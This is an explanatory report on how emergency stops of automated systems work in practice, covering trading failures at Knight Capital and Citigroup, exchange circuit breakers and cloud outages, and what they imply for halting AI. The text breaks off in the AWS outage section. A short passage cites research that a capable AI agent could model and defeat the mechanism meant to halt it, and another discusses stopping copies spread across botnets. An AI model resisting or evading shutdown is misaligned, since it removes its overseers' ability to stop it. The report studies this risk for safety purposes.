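# What real emergency shutdowns of deployed automated systems reveal about stopping AI

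## What it takes to stop a running system

A kill switch is a way, prepared in advance, to stop a running system quickly, whatever it is doing. Escalators, chemical plants, trains and stock exchanges all have one in some form. Legislators have begun to ask for one in artificial intelligence too. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

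Stopping one machine in one room is roughly a single act. But much of today's software runs as many copies at once, on machines in many places and often under several owners, and nobody can halt all of them at the same instant. Someone has to notice the fault, order a stop, get the order to the machines, follow up on the ones that missed it and check that none is still running. The system is off only when all of this is done, and some shutdowns never get that far.

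In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) also objects that the vocabulary of switches and buttons treats stopping as binary, and sorts stops by what makes them hard. An escalator is the easy case because the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is usually safe. A running chemical plant keeps heat and pressure under control, so an abrupt halt can cause a toxic release, and operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it. Perez treats AI agents, meaning AI models set up to take actions with software tools over many steps, as the hardest case, because the developer, the company that deploys the agent and the firm that runs the servers can each stop only part of it.

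### The five stages of stopping time

Stopping time is the time from the start of a fault to confirmation that the last running copy has stopped. It has five stages: detection (noticing the fault), decision (ordering a stop), delivery (getting the order to most machines), clean-up (reaching the rest) and confirmation (checking that no copy is still running).

Detection depends on what the operator has chosen to measure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's records of faults in its AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. One alarm it reproduces went off when more than 4% of calls to a service had failed over the past hour. A lower threshold or a shorter window would catch trouble sooner but cause more false alarms. Those were already common, making up 11.0% of automatic alarms for AI services,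 against 3.8% for other cloud services. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the AI faults, compared with 13.7% of faults in other cloud services. Part of the gap arises because many of the AI services were still in development or preview. But a model can also return a useless or harmful answer without any error in the software around it. An alarm that counts errors will miss this, so the fault goes unnoticed until a user complains.

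Even when all the equipment works, deciding to stop a system can be the slowest step. Perez recounts an accident at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button in reach, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

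With software, the person deciding also has to weigh the harm a shutdown would do. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposed incident-response plan for AI developers, warns that shutting down a widely used model can break customers' products and drive them to a competitor. It recommends that developers decide in advance what should trigger a restriction and who has the authority to order it.

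An order to stop a system goes through the control plane, the systems that operators use to configure and command the machines that do the work. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, distinguishes it from the data plane, which does the work itself. To start a new virtual server, for example, the control plane has to find a physical machine with room, attach storage and a network connection, and issue credentials. The data plane then runs the server. According to AWS, the control plane is statistically more likely to fail because it has many more moving parts. This is a problem for anyone trying to stop a system, because the order to halt the harmful copies depends on a less reliable part than the one running them.

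Often the order is to roll the system back to an earlier version or setting that worked, rather than halt it. This ends the fault and keeps the service up, and engineers can do it before they understand what went wrong. Of the serious AI faults that Chen and colleagues examined, faulty code caused 21.5%, but engineers ended 15.2% by rolling back and only 7.6% by changing code. Rolling back requires an earlier version that somebody has kept and knows to be good, and a hasty rollback can make matters worse, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

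Clean-up covers the machines that missed the stop order because they were off, out of contact or not on the operator's list, as well as any work the system started before it halted. Perez notes that an AI agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that someone has to close each one individually.

It is easy to skip confirming that a copy has stopped, because the control plane can list it as gone while it is still running. *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, a page in the manual for Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines, describes how this happens. A forced deletion does not wait for the machine to confirm that the program has stopped. Kubernetes frees the program's name at once and may start a replacement under the same name. If the original never stopped, two copies are running where the list shows one. Checking every machine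 in turn is better but can still miss copies, because no observer sees all the machines at the same instant, and an order to start a new copy may be in transit between two machines that both look idle.

Engineers usually divide the work differently. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing and fixing cloud faults, gives the standard life cycle as detection, triage (judging how serious the fault is and which team should handle it), diagnosis and mitigation, which ends when the system is operating normally again. This suits people trying to restore a service that has gone down, but it has no separate stage for checking that nothing is left running. A service can look normal to its users while a forgotten copy keeps running elsewhere.

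### Who controls the machines

How long delivery and clean-up take depends heavily on who controls the machines. An operator that owns all of them, as cloud companies do in their own data centres, can command them through its own control plane and, if that fails, send staff to cut the power. The developer of a hosted model has nearly the same control, because users reach the model over a network while the developer or its cloud partners keep the model itself. This is how Anthropic was able to withdraw two models from every user in June 2026.

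Powering down the servers stops the running copies of a model, but the developer still has the model weights, the file of learned numbers. Anyone with a copy of that file and suitable hardware, including the developer, can start the model again later.

Stopping a system takes longer when it runs on other people's machines, even if those people want to help. The maker of a security program may have a corrected version ready within the hour, but the program runs on customers' laptops and servers. Some of these are asleep or offline, and others are too badly broken to download the correction, so their owners have to repair them by hand.

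Stopping a system is different again when someone or something resists. The operator of a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled remotely without their owners' consent, can move to new servers after defenders seize the old ones. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can reinfect computers that people have just cleaned. Perez adds AI agents to this group. A train resists stopping only through its momentum, but a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat that mechanism. Perez cautions that laboratory experiments show such behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

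One AI model can fall into any of these situations, depending on where its copies run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as technically relatively straightforward while AI systems stay inside data centres. In its more pessimistic scenario, many copies run on consumer hardware or a botnet, and the authorities would first have to find the machines. Open-weight models are beyond the developer's control from release, because anyone can download and run them. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these models from their plan because they think its restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

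### How harm adds up

A simple model shows why the last few copies matter. Total harm equals the harm rate per copy, multiplied by the number of copies running, summed over time. If h is the harm one copy does in a minute and N(t) is the number of copies running in minute t, then

H = h × [N(1) + N(2) + N(3) + …]

with the sum continuing until N reaches zero.

In a hypothetical case, a faulty program runs as 1,000 copies, each doing $10 of harm a minute. The operator needs 35 minutes to stop 99% of them. For simplicity, all 1,000 are assumed to keep running until then.

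| Period | Copies running | Minutes | Harm at $10 per copy per minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Until the main stop | 1,000 | 35 | $350,000 |
| Three more days | 10 | 4,320 | $432,000 |

The ten leftover copies do more harm than the main event, and an operator who stopped counting after 35 minutes would miss 55% of the damage. Together the ten cost $100 a minute, so they match the main event's harm after 3,500 minutes, a little under two and a half days. More generally, if a fraction f of the copies survives a main event of T minutes, the survivors match its harm after a further T/f minutes. Finding the last ten copies after one day instead of three would save $288,000, while halving the length of the main event would save $175,000.

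Real cases differ from this in several ways. If the copies multiply, N(t) grows while people deliberate, and each minute of delay does more harm than the one before. If a copy does all its harm in the first second, for instance by deleting a database, letting it run longer adds none. The sum also leaves out harm that the stop itself causes, which can be most of the harm when the system is steering a car or running a hospital. Engineers have to specify a safe state for such systems, which is the condition they should end in so that stopping does no further harm.

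Engineers who run large services reason similarly. Google Cloud advises them to analyse a risk by the time to detect a fault, the time to repair it, the time between failures and the impact on users. An incident's duration alone is a poor guide to the damage it does. In *Rethinking Reliability*, a talk on public reports of software failures, Nash (2022) found no meaningful link between duration and severity in about 7,000 incidents. One incident at Wistia lasted 116 hours and consisted of updating some logs.

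### Limits of the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about emergency stops comes from post-mortems, usually written by the operator whose system failed. Research done inside a company has a similar weakness. Company policy barred Chen and colleagues from publishing Microsoft's actual numbers, so they give the average time to mitigate an AI fault as 1.12 "time units", against 0.65 for other services, without saying how long a unit is. They also excluded every fault that Microsoft's records still listed as active, because the files were incomplete, so the average leaves out stops that had not yet succeeded.

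Organisations mostly don't report the failures they narrowly avoid. Nash's 2022 talk, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, drew on a public database of almost 10,000 incident reports from 613 organisations. Fewer than 1% of the database's early reports looked at near misses, according to *Verica Launches Database for Sharing IT Incident Reports*, an article on its launch. Nash describes an exception from 2019, when engineers at the software company GitLab discovered that an expired certificate would have made their servers reject one another after any network interruption. They wrote up what they called an outage that never happened.

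The same bias affects the best count of stops in AI. Perez took 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms, had two language models classify each one independently, and settled many of the disagreements by hand. In 972 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical mechanism built into the system; companies, agencies and courts accounted for most of the others. Perez points out that the database is less likely to include stops that quietly averted harm. The 80% therefore describes reported failures and cannot be used as a failure rate for AI systems in general.

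Accounts also differ in what they mean by "stopped". Microsoft's records have separate entries for "mitigated" and "resolved". O'Brien and colleagues use "shutdown" to mean taking a model off the market, cutting the power to its servers or destroying it, though only destroying it removes the weights. Perez does not count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete. Perez therefore records no stop in the case of a shopping mall that took its security robots out of service days after one ran into a small child.

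Stopping times are also imprecise. Nash calls the duration of an incident "fuzzy on both ends", since someone has to choose when it began and when it was over. *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, an O'Reilly chapter by engineers who set out to measure their own responses, describes having to agree on start and end times before measuring anything. A few very long incidents can also dominate an average. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations to show that average recovery times are a poor basis for decisions or for spotting trends. Nash repeated the exercise with about 7,000 incidents, artificially shortening half of them, and in about a third of the runs the average still appeared to get worse. A stopping time is therefore more useful for a single case than as part of an average, and only when it is given with the two events that started and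 ended the count.

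## Runaway trading: human decisions and automatic halts

Some of the best-documented emergency stops come from stock trading. Exchanges record the time of every trade, and regulators can demand a firm's logs and emails, so the account of a failure does not depend on what the firm chooses to publish. Conditions are also nearly ideal for a quick stop, because the firm owns the machines, no customer has to install a repair, and the software does not resist being stopped. Slow stops usually happen because people have not noticed the fault or have not decided what to do about it.

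### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It sent many of its orders to market through an automatic router called SMARS. For each customer order, called the parent, the router sent out smaller child orders until it had bought or sold the full amount. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the router became unable to detect when a parent order had been filled.

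In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter in that code added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on.

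In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's switch, a yes-or-no flag on each order. They installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check the work, and no one checked it. The flag still started Power Peg on that server, while it started the new code on the other seven.

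The first warning came before the market opened on 1 August. Some customers had sent flagged orders for early trading, and at about 8:01 a.m. an internal system began sending emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight employees received 97 of them before the 9:30 open. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the open either.

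When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly and the eighth sent child orders without limit. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it could not pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. (The 4 million figure refers to completed trades in the settlement order, but to orders sent in an SEC (2013) press release.) In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

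When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

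They then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, because it was the latest change and a rollback is a standard remedy. But the earlier version contained Power Peg, and flagged orders were still arriving, so the seven servers began to do what the eighth was doing.

Knight therefore seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes reaching the decision to stop. The problem was detected quickly after the open, and sending a stop command to eight servers inside one firm should not have taken long. The SEC gives no time for the failed rollback or the final order to stop, so outsiders can't work out the exact split. It did find that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that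 guidance, staff treated an emergency as a debugging problem. Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group had strategies that stopped automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

Knight's loss did not end when the orders stopped, because it still held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran. The positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so a $2 million limit connected to the router would have tripped in roughly the first second.

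Here too, the time taken to stop depends on the starting point. It was about 45 minutes from the opening bell and about two and a quarter hours from the first warning email.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London broker made a potentially far larger mistake. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both investigated. The timeline comes mainly from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds details of the bank's controls.

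The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a risk the bank was taking on for a client, but entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. One field on the screen would normally have shown this total, but its price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of minus one. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see.

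At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second box that gave the remaining total as about $196 billion. Further controls acted on the orders after that.

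| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system refused (closed markets, missing data) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

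Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value without a human decision. The rest did less damage than it might have because the bank's algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The orders began to trade at 08:56:40. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen, expecting to see a long position of about $1.1 billion, which would gain if share prices rose. The screen showed a short position of $800 million that was growing fast. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. It took more than ten minutes to notice the problem and about three and a half more to find and cancel the order, just under 14 minutes in all.

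The bank had two teams that were supposed to notice this sooner. One watched a screen that received 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds. Because of staff leave, that team had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that did not normally monitor such orders. While the alerts were on the screen, the covering desk's staff were phoning other desks and checking the newswires to find out why European shares were falling. The second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

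Knight's staff had 97 unread emails, and Citigroup's had about a thousand warnings and alerts, but no one responsible for stopping either system acted on them. A single hard limit would have helped, while more alerts probably would not. Citigroup's New York desk had a limit on the total value of a basket, introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion in 2022, but the bank had never installed one in London. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the entire basket before any of it reached the market.

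Another control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived, but the threshold was too high. Citigroup had raised it from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the accident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. The bank returned the threshold to 5% four days after the accident and installed the London basket limit a week later.

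### Halts that need no human decision

A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when a measurement crosses a set limit. Stock and futures exchanges have used several kinds, which show how quickly a system can stop when nobody has to agree to it.

The shortest well-known example comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices dropped by about 9% and recovered within minutes. Much of that afternoon's trading was in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Many traders leave stop orders with an exchange to sell if the price falls to a certain level. In a falling market, these orders can trigger one another, as each sale pushes the price down to the level of the next.

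CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) explains that before executing stop orders, the exchange's software checks whether they would move the price beyond a permitted range, which was six index points for the E-mini. If they would, the software suspends trading. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, but the software executes none of them. On May 6, it suspended E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, when the price reached its low for the day. The price rose when trading resumed.

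CME Group credits the pause with drawing in buyers, but it was defending its own market in a paper published four days after the crash, and the timing of the recovery alone cannot prove that the pause caused it. Members of an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, but they thought five seconds might be too short after major news. A brief pause gives buyers time to return when a chain of automatic orders is pushing prices down, but it can do much less when traders have a good reason to sell.

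The pause also covered only one market. Individual shares trade on many exchanges at once, and some kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. At 2:46:10 the NYSE switched shares of Accenture, a large and healthy consulting firm, into a slower trading mode. Other exchanges had no matching rule, so orders went to them instead, and at 2:47:54 Accenture traded at one cent. CME Group blames this lack of coordination for much of the crash. As a futures exchange operator, it has an interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it. Halting a system in only one of the places where it can act may move the activity to the others.

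The United States already had a circuit breaker covering all its stock exchanges. It did not trip in 2010 because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. In 2012 the exchanges lowered the threshold and switched to the broader S&P 500. Since then, a fall of 7% from the previous day's close halts all trading in shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

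The exchanges reviewed the market-wide circuit breaker's performance in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). A central system receives a new value of the index every second. When the index has fallen 7%, the system sends a message to all its subscribers, and each exchange then sends out a halt order for every share it lists. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the circuit breaker halted trading four times in eight trading days.

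| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt (New York) | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Each time, more than 9,000 stocks stopped trading, along with about 900,000 types of option (contracts to buy or sell at a set price). Roughly 5,000 option trades still went through after the halts began, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

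CME was the exception because it did not subscribe to the data feed that carried the halt messages. Its staff waited on a conference call for the NYSE to announce each halt, then stopped trading in the affected futures by hand. The call was already open, everyone on it knew what to do, and nobody had to argue about whether to stop, but it still took about a minute each time. Over the four halts, about 4,400 futures and options contracts traded at CME during these delays, and CME let those trades stand. A minute is probably close to the best that prepared staff can do, and most organisations are less prepared than an exchange.

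These breakers work because the exchanges have a number that a computer can check every second and that everyone accepts as a sign of trouble. Stopping is also tolerable, since orders can wait while the market is shut. There is often no such number for harmful answers from an AI model.

Setting the limit has been hard even for a share index. The first breakers were introduced in 1988, after the Dow fell by 22.6% on 19 October 1987. They tripped when the index fell by a fixed number of points, and the lower limit was then equal to a 12% drop. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage, so the limits, like Citigroup's 15% control, became unsuitable while nobody changed them. In January 1997 the exchanges raised the lower limit to 350 points, then about 5.4%. By October 350 points was only 4.5%, and the breaker tripped for the first time, on a fall that officials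 later judged too small to justify a halt. The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first limit at 10%, which was too high to trigger a halt during the flash crash.

The exchanges also test the market-wide breaker four times a year. While preparing a test in 2019, they found that the main exchanges had different plans for reopening the morning after a full-day closure. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month the breaker tripped four times.

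After 2010 the exchanges added halts for single shares, which pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too fast. On 24 August 2015 these halts paused trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Many of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that trading paused in 302 of 1,569 such funds.

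Part of the reason was another safeguard, the NYSE's protections against a crash, which kept nearly half of the shares held by these funds from trading when the market opened that morning. Without current prices for those shares, traders could not easily tell what a fund was worth. The prices of many funds plunged, which set off the single-share halts. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a large fund made up of Nasdaq shares, which do not open on the NYSE, also swung violently. But it shows that separate automatic stops can trigger one another when each responds only to its own part of the market.

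### Rules for trading firms

Exchanges operate circuit breakers, but separate rules cover the firms that send in the orders. The main American one is the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Firms had to comply with most of it from July 2011, before Knight's accident. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

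Knight's efforts to comply with the rule were superficial. Its compliance staff listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not ask what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the accident. Because of a drafting error, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule.

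Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed the system involved but did not look at the others. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule, and the $12 million penalty was less than 3% of the $460 million Knight had already lost. A fine of that size was unlikely to lead firms to build an off switch if the fear of such a loss had not.

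The Market Access Rule is mostly about keeping bad orders out, and its specific requirements do not include an off switch. The SEC nonetheless criticised Knight for having no way to halt the router. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the regulator had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so brokers had to learn what it required from the Knight order. It adds that some of the criticisms, including the one about the missing halt control, seemed to come from a different regulation that the SEC had proposed in 2013 but not yet adopted.

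Since January 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, each order came from. This would have helped at Knight, where staff could not work out the source of the positions they were seeing.

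However, cancelling orders does not halt the program that produces them. Knight's router would have replaced any cancelled orders with new ones. At Citigroup, most of the $24.6 billion still free to trade was waiting inside the bank's own algorithm and had not yet gone to an exchange. A firm could comply with the letter of the European rule and still have no quick way to stop either kind of system. Cancellation also does not undo completed trades, which caused both firms' losses.

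British regulators fined Citigroup for breaching broader duties, such as having effective controls against mistaken orders. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls since 2018. It also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never sent a trial order through all of them in sequence. Such a test might have shown that an oversized basket could pass through them all.

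### Whether halts cause harm

Some economists and traders argue that a halt can cause the selling it is meant to prevent, which is known as the magnet effect. If traders expect the market to close after a 7% fall, they have a reason to sell at 6%, while they still can. If enough of them sell, they will push the price down to the limit.

On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it was open for less than half an hour in total. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Later that year, a US advisory subcommittee cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as prices neared the 7% limit, and recommended raising the first US limit from 7% to 10%.

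The first use of the American circuit breaker, on 27 October 1997, had gone similarly. It halted trading at 2:36 p.m. The market reopened half an hour later, fell again, and at 3:30 p.m. hit the second limit, which closed it for the rest of the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, the general view afterwards was that selling may have increased because the two limits were close together and traders risked being shut out until the next day.

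*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a paper described by MIT Sloan, uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a circuit breaker. Prices were generally lower with one, which shows that a breaker can affect prices before it trips. The size of the effect in a real market depends on how closely investors behave like those in the model.

The MWCB Working Group looked for a magnet effect in March 2020, meaning that the limits themselves draw prices toward them, and found none. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell by as much as 6.07% but recovered some of the loss before reaching the 7% limit. On 16 March it fell to 12.18% below the previous close without reaching the next limit, at 13%. After each of the four halts the index fell further before it settled, which the group took as a sign that prices were moving to a level set by the market rather than by the limits. The group also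 found that prices became steadier once trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm.

The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had already hit their own limit overnight. On 16 March the market was open for about a second. Traders had little or no time to rush to sell before these halts, so those days could hardly have shown a magnet effect even if one existed. 18 March was the only day when prices slid towards the limit over a couple of hours. We also cannot know how the market would have behaved without the halts.

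A study by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) goes further because it used detailed records of trades and price quotes. It found that traders tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts, whereas a magnet effect would have made them sell harder. Both this study and the Working Group's report come from bodies that represent exchanges, which run the breakers, so neither is neutral. But critics have not produced comparable evidence of a rush to sell in the American market in 2020.

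The length of the halt may explain the difference between China and the United States. A trader who expects to be shut out for 15 minutes has less reason to panic than one who expects to be stuck until the next day. In China in 2016, and in the United States in 1997, the limit that ended trading for the day was close to the one that paused it. The American limits are now further apart, at 7% for the first pause and 20% for ending the day. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit because the market has never come near it under the current rules.

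Kill switches inside trading firms, which regulators began to call for after Knight's accident, face a different objection. *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported fears that shutting down faulty algorithms could backfire. Many firms hold large positions that are safe only because other trades offset them. A switch that stops everything at once also stops the offsetting trades, leaving the firm exposed to price movements. WatersTechnology's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers After Black Monday* makes a similar point about market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at all times. Shutting down their systems can leave them unable to protect themselves when a quick correction might have solved the problem.

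The Prudential Regulation Authority describes a small accident of this type at Citigroup in May 2018. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company to Citigroup from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number of shares at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its size limit. Staff noticed that the purchase had failed and resubmitted an order for 2 million of the shares, but they did not notice that the sale had failed until the day's final auction was over. Without the matching sale, the purchase drove the price up. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

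In this case the automatic block did no harm by itself, because it stopped both halves of the trade. The loss came from restarting one half without the other, and the monitoring software contributed by not showing that the two orders belonged together. This supports the critics' point that a stop can leave a firm with an unbalanced position. One possible remedy is to track which orders offset each other and to stop and restart them together.

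A switch can also stop part of a firm's trading instead of all of it. The Citigroup trader in 2022 cancelled one basket while the rest of the bank went on trading. Knight could have disconnected one router. This would have interrupted service to customers whose orders the seven healthy servers were handling correctly, but Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and the argument for waiting weakens quickly when the harm is growing that fast.

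## Rolling back a fault across one company's own data centres

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare each had a large outage in 2025 and published a timeline of it, and each took at least two and a half hours to recover fully. These companies own every machine involved and want the fault to end as soon as possible, so stopping something on many machines should be as quick for them as for anyone. But their data centres are spread over several continents, while a trading firm that wants to stop its own router has only a handful of servers to reach.

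### How a change spreads

Engineers usually release new code through a staged rollout. They install it on a few machines first, watch for errors, and move on to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how Microsoft does this for the service of that name, which receives web requests at more than 210 sites and passes them on to customers' applications. A new version of the service's software takes two to three weeks to reach every site.

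A feature flag is a setting that turns one piece of code on or off without anyone installing a new version, so it is in effect a small kill switch for that code. A company can install the code everywhere with the flag off, switch it on for one region or a few customers at a time, and switch it off again if something breaks.

Settings and other data travel much faster than code. When an Azure Front Door customer changed a routing or security rule, Microsoft aimed to have the change at every site within five to ten minutes. Customers need this speed because they can't wait two weeks for a new blocking rule while under attack. But in all four outages, the machines failed because a piece of data sent by a similarly fast route triggered a flaw in software that had been running without trouble.

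Reversing a faulty change takes longer than spreading it. Software copies the new file to every machine automatically, but to undo it, people first have to work out which of many recent changes caused the trouble and find a version that worked. By then the machines may have crashed, so they have to restart and reload everything they held in memory while a backlog of requests waits.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

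Requests to Google's cloud services pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, traces the outage to a new quota check added to this program on 29 May. Google rolled out the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when someone entered a certain kind of policy. Nobody did so during the rollout, so the fault went undetected. Google had included a "red button" to turn that part of the program off, but had not put it behind a feature flag or added error handling for missing data.

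At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields and crashed, then restarted and crashed on them again.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes. Within ten they had found the cause and begun preparing the red button, a switch built for this piece of code. It was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40. This is probably about the best that a company can expect with a fault on this scale. Even so, the switch took half an hour to apply after engineers knew they needed it.

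Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that their requests overloaded the database they all read from. Two hours into the outage, an update in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* reported that the underlying fault was over everywhere else. Engineers limited how many copies could start at the same time and sent some of the traffic to other databases. The region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. Some Google products took longer, and Google's public incident entry stayed open for 7 hours 27 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025).

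Google believes a feature flag would have exposed the flaw before it reached customers, but that would also have required someone to enter a policy with blank fields while the flag was on in a few places. Google also promised to copy such data to its regions gradually instead of all at once, which addresses the problem more directly.

### AWS, 19–20 October 2025

The next outage began in DNS, the system programs use to look up a service's network address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) describes how automated software erased the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

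One program writes plans that list which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic, and three copies of a second program apply them. On the night of 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it finished, another copy had installed a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote this with its old plan. The other copy's routine clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, because it was many generations out of date. This removed every address for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia and left the software unable to install new plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

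| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | DynamoDB's address disappeared |
| 12:38 a.m., 20 October | Engineers identified the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finished restoring the address |
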